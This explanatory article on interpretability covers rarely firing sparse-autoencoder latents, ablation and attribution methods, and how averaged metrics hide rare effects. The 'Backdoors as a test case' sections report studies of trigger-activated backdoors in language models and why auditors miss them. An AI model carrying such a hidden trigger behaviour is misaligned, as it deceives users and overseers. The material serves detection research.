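# Rarely firing features in neural networks and why averaged metrics miss them

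## What a feature is and what it means for one to fire rarely

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally, and a rarely firing feature is one that is active on only a small share of inputs. Mechanistic interpretability is a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by analysing its internal computation. Researchers in this field now break the internal activity of large language models into millions of features, most of which are inactive almost all the time. The usual metrics average a feature's score over a large body of text, so a feature that matters greatly on one input in a million can score close to zero.

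### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Much of the work on features concerns the residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output.

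Single coordinates of an activation are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore commonly look for meaning in directions, each of which can combine many coordinates. If two features have directions $W_1$ and $W_2$ and are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, they contribute $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$ to the activation.

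The definition of a feature is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions and chose to treat a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. The idea that features are directions in activation space is a hypothesis, though a well-supported one.

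A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active as well. Interference is seldom a problem if features are seldom active together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

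Rarity thus makes a feature easy to store but doesn't guarantee that the network will represent it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a general tendency for frequent and important features to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones share directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which returns to the same toy model, describes an intermediate regime in which directions already overlap but the network still leaves some features out. Both accounts concern idealised networks, and it is uncertain how far they apply to a large language model.

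### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each entry $i$ of a large dictionary, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions $d_i$ to rebuild the activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

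ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either silent or positive. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of this kind on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big].$$

The first term punishes bad reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, charges for every unit of activity and so pushes most entries to zero.

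Take an invented activation with four numbers, $x = (5.1, 3.9, 3.0, 0.2)$, from a token in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose that the bias is zero and that three entries fire:

| Entry | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| San Francisco | 5.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (3, 4, 0, 0) |
| Bridges | 3.0 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |

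The contributions add up to $\hat{x} = (5, 4, 3, 0)$, leaving a reconstruction error of $e = (0.1, -0.1, 0, 0.2)$. The squared error is 0.06. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty on a total strength of 10 is 0.1, so the loss for this token is 0.16. The other entries, perhaps millions of them, contribute nothing.

Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call the entries in an SAE's dictionary "features". *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls them "latents", which is a safer word because the entries are products of the SAE's training and may not match any feature of the model.

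The L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of the latents that do fire. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this with an encoder called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and is trained on reconstruction error alone. Under TopK, a latent can have the same raw score on two tokens but fire on only one of them, because more latents outscore it on the other. The survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, covers further variants. Gated SAEs separate the choice of which latents fire from the estimate of how strongly they fire, JumpReLU learns activation thresholds, and BatchTopK sets one total number of active latents for a whole batch of tokens. How often a latent fires therefore depends partly on the encoder used.

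### Firing frequency

The firing frequency $p$ of a latent is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) writes it as $\nu_i = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\,|f_i(x)| \geq \epsilon\,]\big]$, the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the activation reaches a fixed threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Some arithmetic gives a sense of the scale:

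| Firing frequency | Expected firings in a 1,000-token document | Expected firings in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 |

A latent in the last row would fire about once every seven or eight novels. Templeton and colleagues also used a sample of ten million tokens to check for dead latents, those that never fire.

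Most latents in a large dictionary fire rarely. The firing frequencies of all latents add up to the mean number of active latents per token, called $L_0$. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had 34 million latents, of which about 12 million fired at least once on the sample, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The average live latent therefore fired on fewer than 1 token in 40,000. The typical live latent probably fired even less often, because a few latents that fire very often raise the average. In the worst dictionary that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* examined, about 10% of latents fired more than 90% of the time.

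There is no agreed cut-off between rare and common features. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen latents, counts a latent as low-density if it fires on fewer than 0.1% of tokens in one family of dictionaries, or fewer than 0.012% in another, with the limits scaled to dictionary size. A latent that fires on one token in a million is far below both limits. Very rare latents also seem harder to trigger on purpose. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) sorted latents into quarters by rarity and tried to make each latent fire. The best of eight attempts succeeded 62% of the time in the rarest quarter, compared with 97% or 98% in the others.

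A frequency per token doesn't convert directly into a frequency per document, because firings cluster within documents. Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 10,000 and documents are 1,000 tokens long. If firings were independent, the latent would fire at least once in about 9.5% of documents. If it instead tracks a topic and fires 50 times in every document on that topic, it fires in only 1 document in 500. The per-token frequency is the same in both cases, but the number of documents in which the latent fires differs by a factor of almost 50.

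How often a latent fires depends on the text it is measured on as well as the unit used to count. A latent for questions about tax forms may be rare in web pages and common among the requests to an accounting service. Templeton and colleagues drew their example texts from The Pile and Common Crawl, two public research datasets. They caution that this text contains none of the human–assistant dialogue used in Claude's fine-tuning, so it may give a poor picture of features specific to such dialogue. Even a latent that fires in only one request in a million will fire in about ten requests a day in a service that handles ten million requests daily.

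### Rare concepts, seldom-used features and silent latents

People use "rare feature" to mean different things. One is a concept that is rare in the data, such as an obscure chemical element. One can measure this rarity without any model by counting how often the concept appears in text, as Templeton and colleagues did for the names of elements, cities, animals and foods.

A feature can also be rare in the sense that the model seldom uses it. How often a direction helps produce the output can differ a good deal from how often the concept turns up. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and have no function. The model would never use such a feature, even though it would often be active.

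Researchers can most easily measure how rarely a *latent* fires, but this depends on the dictionary as well as the model. A common concept can be spread over many rare latents. For example, one San Francisco latent in Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific. A latent can also stop firing while its concept is still in the text. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) measured this by adding compatible adjectives to a noun and recording which of the noun's latents stopped firing. One cause is absorption, in which a specialised latent fires in place of a general one. For this reason, Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against assuming that information is absent because a latent is inactive.

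A low $p$ is good evidence about a latent but rather indirect evidence about anything else. Rare latents can be an artefact. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports a cluster of latents with ultra-low firing frequency that all turned out to be the same feature. A rare concept may also have no latent of its own. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that 66.5% of latents devoted to a single token encode tokens of middling frequency (ranks 1,000 to 10,000), against a baseline of 26.7%.

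Rare firing is also distinct from weak firing. Frequency measures how often a latent is above zero, not how far above. A latent can fire on one token in a million with a strength of 40, or on one token in ten with a strength of 0.2. Weak activations tend to be less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fired strongly on references to the bridge and weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues add that rounding small activations down to zero can make a latent's meaning more specific with little loss in reconstruction. This rounding also lowers $p$, so a latent's measured frequency depends partly on the choice of threshold. They also hold that the largest activations affect behaviour most, though weak ones can matter too. Removing single-token latents in the lowest quarter by activation strength still did more damage than removing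 random latents of matched strength.

### Editing a latent and estimating the effect

None of these counts show what a latent does to the output. For that, researchers change the latent and watch the model.

Zero ablation sets a latent's activation to zero and runs the rest of the network. This changes the model's activation vector by $-f_i(x)\,d_i$. In the worked example, ablating the bridge latent turns $(5.1, 3.9, 3.0, 0.2)$ into $(5.1, 3.9, 0, 0.2)$. On a token where the latent doesn't fire, the change is exactly zero, so it can't affect anything downstream. If the latent does fire and ablating it has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have another way to compute the same answer.

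The example kept the error $e$ because feeding the model the edited reconstruction alone, $(5, 4, 0, 0)$, would also change three coordinates that the bridge latent never touched. Real errors are large. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's loss rose to the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the safe edit as $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, which leaves the error unchanged. Here $h$ is the original activation, $D$ is the matrix of decoder directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the latents before and after the change. Keeping the error is essential for a rare latent, because discarding it disturbs every token, while the ablation itself affects one in a million. Even with the error kept, the edited activation may be one the model would never produce naturally.

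Mean ablation replaces the latent's activation with a fixed reference value $r_i$, usually an average, applying the edit $(r_i - f_i(x))\,d_i$. This is meant to remove the information in the latent's variation while keeping its typical level. For a latent that fires half the time, mean ablation and zero ablation can differ a lot. If a latent fires once in a million tokens with an activation of 3, its average over all tokens is 0.000003, so mean ablation is almost the same as zero ablation. An average over a hand-picked set of prompts could be much larger.

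Steering changes the activation along a latent's direction, whether or not the latent would have fired. One can add a fixed multiple of $d_i$ or clamp the latent to a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues clamped latents at every token position and left the error unchanged. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent clamped to ten times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering works for rarely firing latents because it needs no text on which they fire, but it measures what the direction *can* do. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others in which an edit along a chosen direction changed the model's answer through a pathway that was dormant before the intervention.

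Attribution estimates the effect of an edit without performing it. One backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla F$ of an output $F$, such as the log-probability of an answer, with respect to the activation. For zero ablation, the estimate on one token is $-f_i(x)\,d_i\cdot\nabla F$, and the same gradient works for every latent. On two test prompts, Templeton and colleagues found that ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attributions and 0.12 with plain activations. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested the method on four pairs of models and SAEs in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Among ablations with a nonzero effect, attribution predicted the sign correctly in 91–97% of cases, while a linear regression of the output on the latent's activation did so in 17–35%. Attribution is a linear approximation, so it fails for large edits. At steering strengths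 of five times a latent's maximum activation, it was off by more than half the size of the true effect for most latents.

Guo and colleagues also derive a result that bears directly on rare latents. Averaged over prompts, and for a single token position, the attribution of a zero ablation splits into two parts:

$$\alpha = -\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]\;\mathbb{E}[d_i\cdot\nabla F]\;-\;\mathrm{cov}(f_i,\; d_i\cdot\nabla F)$$

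The first part multiplies the latent's average activation by the model's average sensitivity. The second measures whether the model is more sensitive on the prompts where the latent fires, and it can be the larger part when the latent fires rarely. Suppose a latent fires on 1 prompt in 1,000 with a strength of 10, and the model's sensitivity to its direction is 2 on that prompt and 0 on all the others. The true average is −0.02, but the product of the averages is −0.00002, which is too small by a factor of a thousand.

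## How a rarely firing feature can decide what a model does

A feature's firing frequency is measured over a whole body of text, but a model computes its output one token at a time. Each prediction depends on the features active at the current token and, through attention (the mechanism that moves information between token positions), on those active earlier in the same text. How often these features fire in other texts doesn't affect the prediction.

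### The effect at a single token

A language model turns its final activation $x$ into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Leaving out a rescaling step, the logit of token $t$ is $u_t\cdot x$, where $u_t$ is a fixed direction belonging to that token. Since $x$ is roughly a sum of feature contributions, the gap between the logits of two candidate tokens, A and B, is

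$$\ell_A-\ell_B\;\approx\;\sum_i f_i\;d_i\cdot(u_A-u_B).$$

This sum does not include the frequency $p$, so a feature that fires with a given strength has the same effect whether it fires on one token in ten or one in ten million. In an invented example, all the other features together favour B by 3, so A gets about 5% of the probability that the two tokens share. A rare feature then fires with a strength of 10, and its direction favours A by 0.6 per unit. This shifts the gap by 6 towards A, which puts A ahead by 3 and raises its share to about 95%. Ablating the feature returns A's share to about 5%.

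Features in earlier layers act through the rest of the network, which is nonlinear, so such a simple sum can't give their effect. Later layers can amplify the effect, or cancel it if the model has another way to reach the same answer. The effect can also outlast the token on which the feature fires, because attention can carry it to later positions and whatever the model writes becomes part of its input. A single firing can therefore change a whole reply.

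### Why training produces rare features

How often a feature fires matters during training, because training minimises the average loss. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens and lowers the loss by $g$ each time, it lowers the average by $p \times g$. A feature that fires on one token in a million and lowers the loss by 5 each time therefore lowers the average as much as one that fires on one token in a hundred and lowers the loss by 0.0005.

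In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this rule for networks that learn a mixture of linear regression tasks. They define a feature's utility as $\pi\lambda$, where $\pi$ is the frequency of its task and $\lambda$ is the loss on that task from leaving the feature out. The best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility. If the lowest utility among those is $c$, a feature of frequency $\pi$ is kept only if $\lambda \geq c/\pi$, so making a feature a thousand times rarer makes the minimum $\lambda$ a thousand times larger. In this idealised setting, the rare features that a trained network contains are the ones that help a great deal when they fire.

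A network can leave a feature out because of its low importance as well as its rarity. In a toy experiment, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compressed 32 equally frequent features into eight dimensions, making each feature 10% less important than the one before. The network dropped the ten least important features entirely and represented the other 22 well.

A network also has to retain a rare feature between occurrences. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps between appearances. Narrow networks learned a little of the task each time it appeared, then lost it as training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept what they had learned and built on it. The proposed explanation is that a wide network has enough capacity to learn the common tasks almost completely, after which those tasks produce only weak updates and stop overwriting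 the rare one. When Huang and colleagues inserted novel tasks into the pretraining text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the infrequent and complex ones. Larger models should therefore contain more rare features.

In language, rare cases together make up enough of the data to matter. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn discrete skills, called quanta, in order from most to least frequently used, and that these frequencies follow a power law. If the $k$-th most used skill has a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the skills beyond the first $n$ have a total frequency roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each skill ranked between 10,000 and 1,000,000 accounts for less than one use in 2.6 million, but together they account for about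 0.7% of all uses.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) makes a similar argument about classification. When subpopulation frequencies have a long tail, a dataset contains many subpopulations that appear only once. Their combined weight is large enough that a learner that ignores them does substantially worse on new data. But the learner can't tell in advance which of these single examples are useful, so near-optimal accuracy requires memorising some useless ones too, as *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) points out. Some of what a network stores about rare inputs is therefore probably useless.

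Evidence from real pretraining broadly fits the idea that models learn common things first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens while a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens. A typical token's loss stayed flat, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop tended to come later for less frequent tokens. A given token's loss dropped at about the same point in runs with different random seeds, which suggests that the timing depends mostly on the data.

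The picture of skills learned strictly in order has limits. The quanta model assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p$. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, so real networks may learn rare skills sooner than this assumption implies. The amount of distinct text also limits learning, because repeated passes over the same corpus create no new rare skills, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes in its derivation of the quanta law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) distinguishes weak superposition, in which the network leaves out the rarer features, from strong superposition, in which it represents all features with overlapping directions. Under strong superposition, a rare feature survives but with more interference.

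Training can also damage rare knowledge after a model has learned it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding by Pinto and others that weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks parameters during training, harms low-frequency tokens most. This damage doesn't show up in the aggregate training loss.

### Ablating latents that respond to one token

These arguments give reasons to expect rare features with large effects, but checking whether language models have such features requires ablating some. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* ablates latents that respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as *triangle*, *triangles* and *triangular*. It covers six models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and three families of SAEs.

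The researchers ran the models on 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. Wherever a latent fired, they removed its contribution and recorded the change in the logit of its own token. They averaged this change over only the positions where the latent fired, so the other positions didn't pull the average toward zero. For each single-token latent, they randomly drew controls from the other latents in the same SAE whose typical activation was within a factor of two of its own.

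On Gemma-2-2B, single-token latents did more damage than their magnitude-matched controls. The comparison used 2,626 pairs for one SAE family and 4,574 for another, and the rank-biserial correlation was between 0.56 and 0.70, where 0 means no difference and 1 means more damage in every pair. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, the effect was statistically significant in 178 of 208 layers.

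The typical effect was nonetheless tiny in most of the models:

| Model and SAE family | Median change in the token's logit | Resulting cut in the token's odds | Median change for controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | −0.0024 | 0.2% | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | −0.0050 | 0.5% | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | −0.0055 | 0.5% | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | −0.0030 | 0.3% | −0.00038 |
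| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | −0.0270 | 2.7% | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | −0.3744 | 31% | −0.00120 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | −0.0031 | 0.3% | 0.00000 |

The third column assumes that the logits of all other tokens stay fixed. Means are much larger than medians because a minority of latents account for most of the total effect. In Gemma-2-9B the mean change per layer ranged from −0.006 to −0.616, and in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B it was −1.83, enough to cut the token's odds by 84%. The effect also depends on which SAE is used. A latent for the token *al* in one layer of Gemma-2-2B had an effect of −0.38 in one SAE and −2.72 in another.

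Two details of the design limit what we can conclude from these numbers. First, the latent fires when the model reads its token, but the logit measures how likely the model is to write the same token next, which is seldom the correct next token. A change in that logit is evidence of influence, but it may not change what the model writes. Second, the controls are an easy comparison, because there is no particular reason to expect a latent unrelated to *triangle* to affect the logit of *triangle*. Such a latent may not even fire at the positions tested, in which case ablating it does nothing. The control medians, all close to zero, are consistent with this.

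These latents are also not all rare. Eight examples from the first layer of GPT-2 Small fired on between 0.009% and 0.024% of tokens, or roughly one token in 11,000 to one in 4,000. But the sample also includes latents for function words, which are some of the most common tokens in English, and those latents presumably fire far more often. The researchers excluded any latent that was active on fewer than five of their 524,288 tokens, so they tested nothing rarer than about one firing in 105,000 tokens.

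Among the latents tested, those for rarer kinds of token did not have the largest effects when removed. Ablation moved the logit by more than 0.1 for 58% of latents for numbers and 38% of those for function words, compared with 13% of those for content nouns and proper nouns. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* is therefore good evidence that latents firing on one token in several thousand can have causal effects. It provides no evidence about latents that fire once in a million tokens, and it does not support the idea that effects grow with rarity.

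### Backdoors as a test case

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Backdoors make a useful test because researchers know the trigger and can measure the behaviour, so they can check whether a latent that fires only on triggered inputs causes the behaviour.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, compared a normal model with a backdoored one, each on inputs with and without the trigger. They measured the logit of the backdoor's target answer minus that of the correct answer. For one trigger phrase in a news classification task, this difference rose by 18.7. Adding the trigger to the normal model accounted for 0.5 of the rise, and running the backdoored model without the trigger accounted for almost none. The remaining 18.2, or 97%, appeared only when the backdoored model received the trigger.

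Some latents followed the same pattern. One had an average activation of 0.4 or 0.5 in the three harmless conditions and 14.1 in the fourth. Others behaved differently. One was active at 13 to 16 in the harmless conditions and fell to zero when the backdoor operated, and another rose from about 28 to 53.

Zeng and colleagues examined the 60 latents that contributed most to the shift in each of six backdoors. In the three dirty-label backdoors, 91 of the 180 latents were nearly inactive unless the backdoored model received the trigger, compared with only 38 of 180 in the three clean-label backdoors. An auditor who looked only for normally inactive latents would miss most of the mechanism in the clean-label backdoors.

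### Detecting a trigger and carrying the behaviour

A latent that fires only on the trigger may still have no part in producing the behaviour. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined this in *LLM Forensics*, using Gaperon, a suite of mostly English and French language models with a harmless backdoor. One fixed trigger sequence makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German. Earlier work on the 8-billion-parameter model found that early attention heads gather the French trigger at its last token, the residual stream carries the signal through the middle layers, and the last layer converts it into French words.

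The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention heads and the MLP, the two main components of each layer. They then used F1 to score how well each latent separated 5,000 triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests. F1 combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that fall on triggers) with recall (the share of triggers on which it fires), and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. With 5,000 triggered prompts, a score that rounds to 1.000 allows only about five errors. The ordinary text alone came to about 100 million tokens, so latents that score this well fire at most about once in 20 million tokens of trigger-free text, far less often than anything in the single-token study.

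They tested the best-scoring latents in two ways. Ablation removed up to ten of them on triggered prompts, and steering added one latent's direction to prompts without the trigger. These were the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, with JumpReLU SAEs trained on text that contained extra triggered examples:

| Language | Site | Best F1 | Switched by steering | Fall in switching after ablation |
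|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contained near-perfect detectors, but only latents in the residual stream controlled which language the model wrote in. In one residual SAE, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. Removing only the best latent, which almost never fires, produced most of the effect, with a fall of 67 points for French and 90 for German.

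Antoun and colleagues conclude that near-perfect detection does not reliably indicate a latent's causal role. They attribute the difference between sites to the residual stream, which carries the accumulated signal. An attention or MLP latent captures only one component's contribution, and the behaviour can persist without it.

Attribution can mislead in the same way. In the residual stream after the last layer, the best French latent fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers. A gradient-based estimate ranked it among the 20 most influential latents on 92% of the prompts. Yet steering with it or the two other candidates never switched the output to French on more than 3% of prompts, and removing all three left the behaviour intact (71% before, 77% after). These latents probably reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

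With the SAEs in the table, ablation almost eliminated the German backdoor, but steering never produced German. The researchers suggest that a single direction is too weak a cue to bring out German, which makes up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a latent at the same layer, from an SAE trained without any triggered text, switched the output to German for 93% of ordinary prompts.

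Each entry in the table is a maximum over several SAEs, so the best detector and the best intervention in a row can come from different SAEs. The ablations also discarded the SAE's reconstruction error. The researchers counted a result only if the model still switched languages on at least half the triggered prompts when using the reconstruction alone, and half the residual SAEs in this comparison failed that test. Other backdoors may use other layers or positions, but the difference between detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour seems the most likely finding to carry over.

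An auditor who doesn't know the trigger faces a harder task. Such an auditor would have to rely on SAEs trained without triggered text. Besides the German latent, these yielded one that steered 91% of ordinary prompts into French. But their reconstructions largely broke the backdoor, leaving French on 16% of triggered prompts and German on none, so ablation could reveal little about how the trigger works. (Comparing a suspect model with a clean one is another way to look for backdoors.)

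### Rarity and importance

Rarity alone does not make a feature important. The attention and MLP detectors in Gaperon fire extremely rarely and have almost no effect on the output. Some rare features may be traces of useless memorised examples. Common features can also matter. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that latents active on more than 10% of tokens can reflect genuine features of the model.

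A model may also handle a rare input without any single feature deciding the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Liu and others in which two families of language models handled rare tokens through specialisation spread over many neurons. Removing one part of such a mechanism might barely change the output, even if the whole mechanism decides it.

Some evidence points the other way. The selection argument predicts that rare features that survive training should have large effects when they fire. The residual latents in Gaperon show that such features can exist, although researchers built that case on purpose. The correlations across dictionaries are mixed. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found that rarely firing latents were more likely to be causal in three types of SAE and less likely in a fourth. On balance, a low firing frequency seems to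 be weak evidence for or against a feature's importance, but it does make an ordinary test likely to miss the feature.

### From a test sample to deployment

Suppose a feature fires once in 100 million tokens. If firings are independent, the chance of seeing it depends on the sample as follows:

| Tokens processed | Expected firings | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 524,288 (the single-token study's sample) | 0.005 | 0.5% |
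| 10 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 trillion | 10,000 | practically certain |

A feature that fires on average once per 100 million tokens would probably not fire at all in a test on ten million tokens, but it would fire about 10,000 times in a deployment that processed a trillion. A tester would need about 300 million tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. One firing is too few to estimate the feature's typical effect. The single-token study used a minimum of five, which would take about 500 million tokens on average.

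A feature that fires 10,000 times may affect far fewer replies. Firings cluster within documents, so all 10,000 might come from only a few hundred documents, and a small test is then even less likely to include one of them. If the feature changes the output on 1% of firings, 100 outputs change. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the feature does, since 100 replies in the wrong language matter less than 100 pieces of malicious code.

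The calculation also assumes that deployment text resembles test text. Backdoors break this assumption because anyone who knows the trigger can put it in every request.

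## How averaging hides an effect confined to a few inputs

Researchers usually score part of a model by how much worse the model does without it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines this score as the average loss of the ablated model minus that of the intact model, over a chosen set of inputs. Ablating a latent that fires rarely changes nothing on almost all of those inputs.

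### The dilution identity

Let $\delta(x)$ be the rise in the model's loss on input $x$ after zero-ablating a latent with activation $f(x)$ and firing frequency $p$. The average of $\delta$ splits into a part for inputs on which the latent fires and a part for inputs on which it is silent:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] \;=\; p\;\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid f>0]\;+\;(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid f=0].$$

Since zero ablation changes nothing when the latent is silent, the second part is exactly zero and

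$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] \;=\; p\;\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid f>0].$$

The average effect over all inputs is therefore the firing frequency times the average effect on inputs where the latent fires. This holds however nonlinear the model is, as long as the runs with and without the latent treat the SAE's reconstruction error the same way. Delisle and Tan (2026) meet this condition in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* by comparing the reconstruction without the latent to the full reconstruction.

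Take two invented latents. Latent A fires on 10% of tokens, and ablating it raises the loss by 0.01 nats each time. Latent B fires on one token in a million, and ablating it raises the loss by 5 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats cuts the probability of the correct token by 1%, while a rise of 5 nats divides it by 148.)

| Latent | Firing frequency | Conditional effect | Population-mean effect |
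|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.01 nats | 0.001 nats |
| B | 0.000001 | 5 nats | 0.000005 nats |

B scores 200 times lower than A, although its effect when active is 500 times larger.

### Effects on later tokens

An "input" can be a token or a whole sequence. In a language model, the identity is exact only for sequences, because ablating a latent can also change the loss at later tokens where the latent doesn't fire.

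Guo and colleagues found many latents that acted this way. They used a statistical method to select latents for tasks such as naming a country's capital, then compared each latent's attribution with the prediction of a linear probe that read only the final position. In GPT-2 and two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no effect for 29–37% of the selected pairs of latent and task, even though the attribution was not negligible. Almost none of those latents ever fired at the final position, so their influence came from earlier positions. Gao and colleagues allowed for such effects by ablating a latent at one token and comparing the logits at that token and at later ones.

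To make the identity exact, let $q$ be the share of sequences in which the latent fires at least once, and let $D$ be the total rise in loss over a sequence. If the latent never fires in a sequence, $D = 0$, so $\mathbb{E}[D] = q\,\mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{at least one firing}]$.

Suppose that ablating B raises the loss by 5 nats on the token where it fires and by 0.05 nats on each of the next 300 tokens. The total is 20 nats, and a researcher who measured only the firing token would miss three-quarters of it. If documents are 1,000 tokens long and B fires at most once per document, it fires in 1 document in 1,000. Its mean effect is 0.02 nats per document, or 0.00002 per token. Counting the later tokens quadruples B's score, but A's is still 50 times as large, assuming A has no effect on later tokens.

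### Replacement values other than zero

The identity also requires the replacement value to be zero. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that researchers generally consider zero ablation unprincipled except for units whose default value is zero, such as SAE latents. For other units, the choice of replacement value can matter a lot. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in image classifiers. Li and Janson searched for the constant that harms the model least. On one language task, the median attention head or MLP block's loss gap with this constant was 11% of its gap under zero ablation and 33% of its gap under mean ablation. For a latent that is zero on 999,999 tokens in a million, the least harmful constant should be very close to zero.

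Mean ablation switches a latent on slightly wherever it was silent. For a rare latent, each of these edits is tiny, but there are many of them. If the latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $m$, its average activation is $pm$. Mean ablation then adds $pm$ on each silent token and removes $m - pm$ on each active one. Averaged over all tokens, both edits come to $p(1-p)m$, so the total change on silent tokens is as large as the total change on active ones.

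Suppose B fires with a strength of 10, so its average is 0.00001. Suppose also that adding one unit of its direction to a silent token raises the loss by 0.1 nats. The silent tokens then contribute 0.000001 nats to the mean, a fifth as much as the tokens on which B fires. A researcher who divided the total by $p$ to recover the conditional effect would get 6 nats instead of 5.

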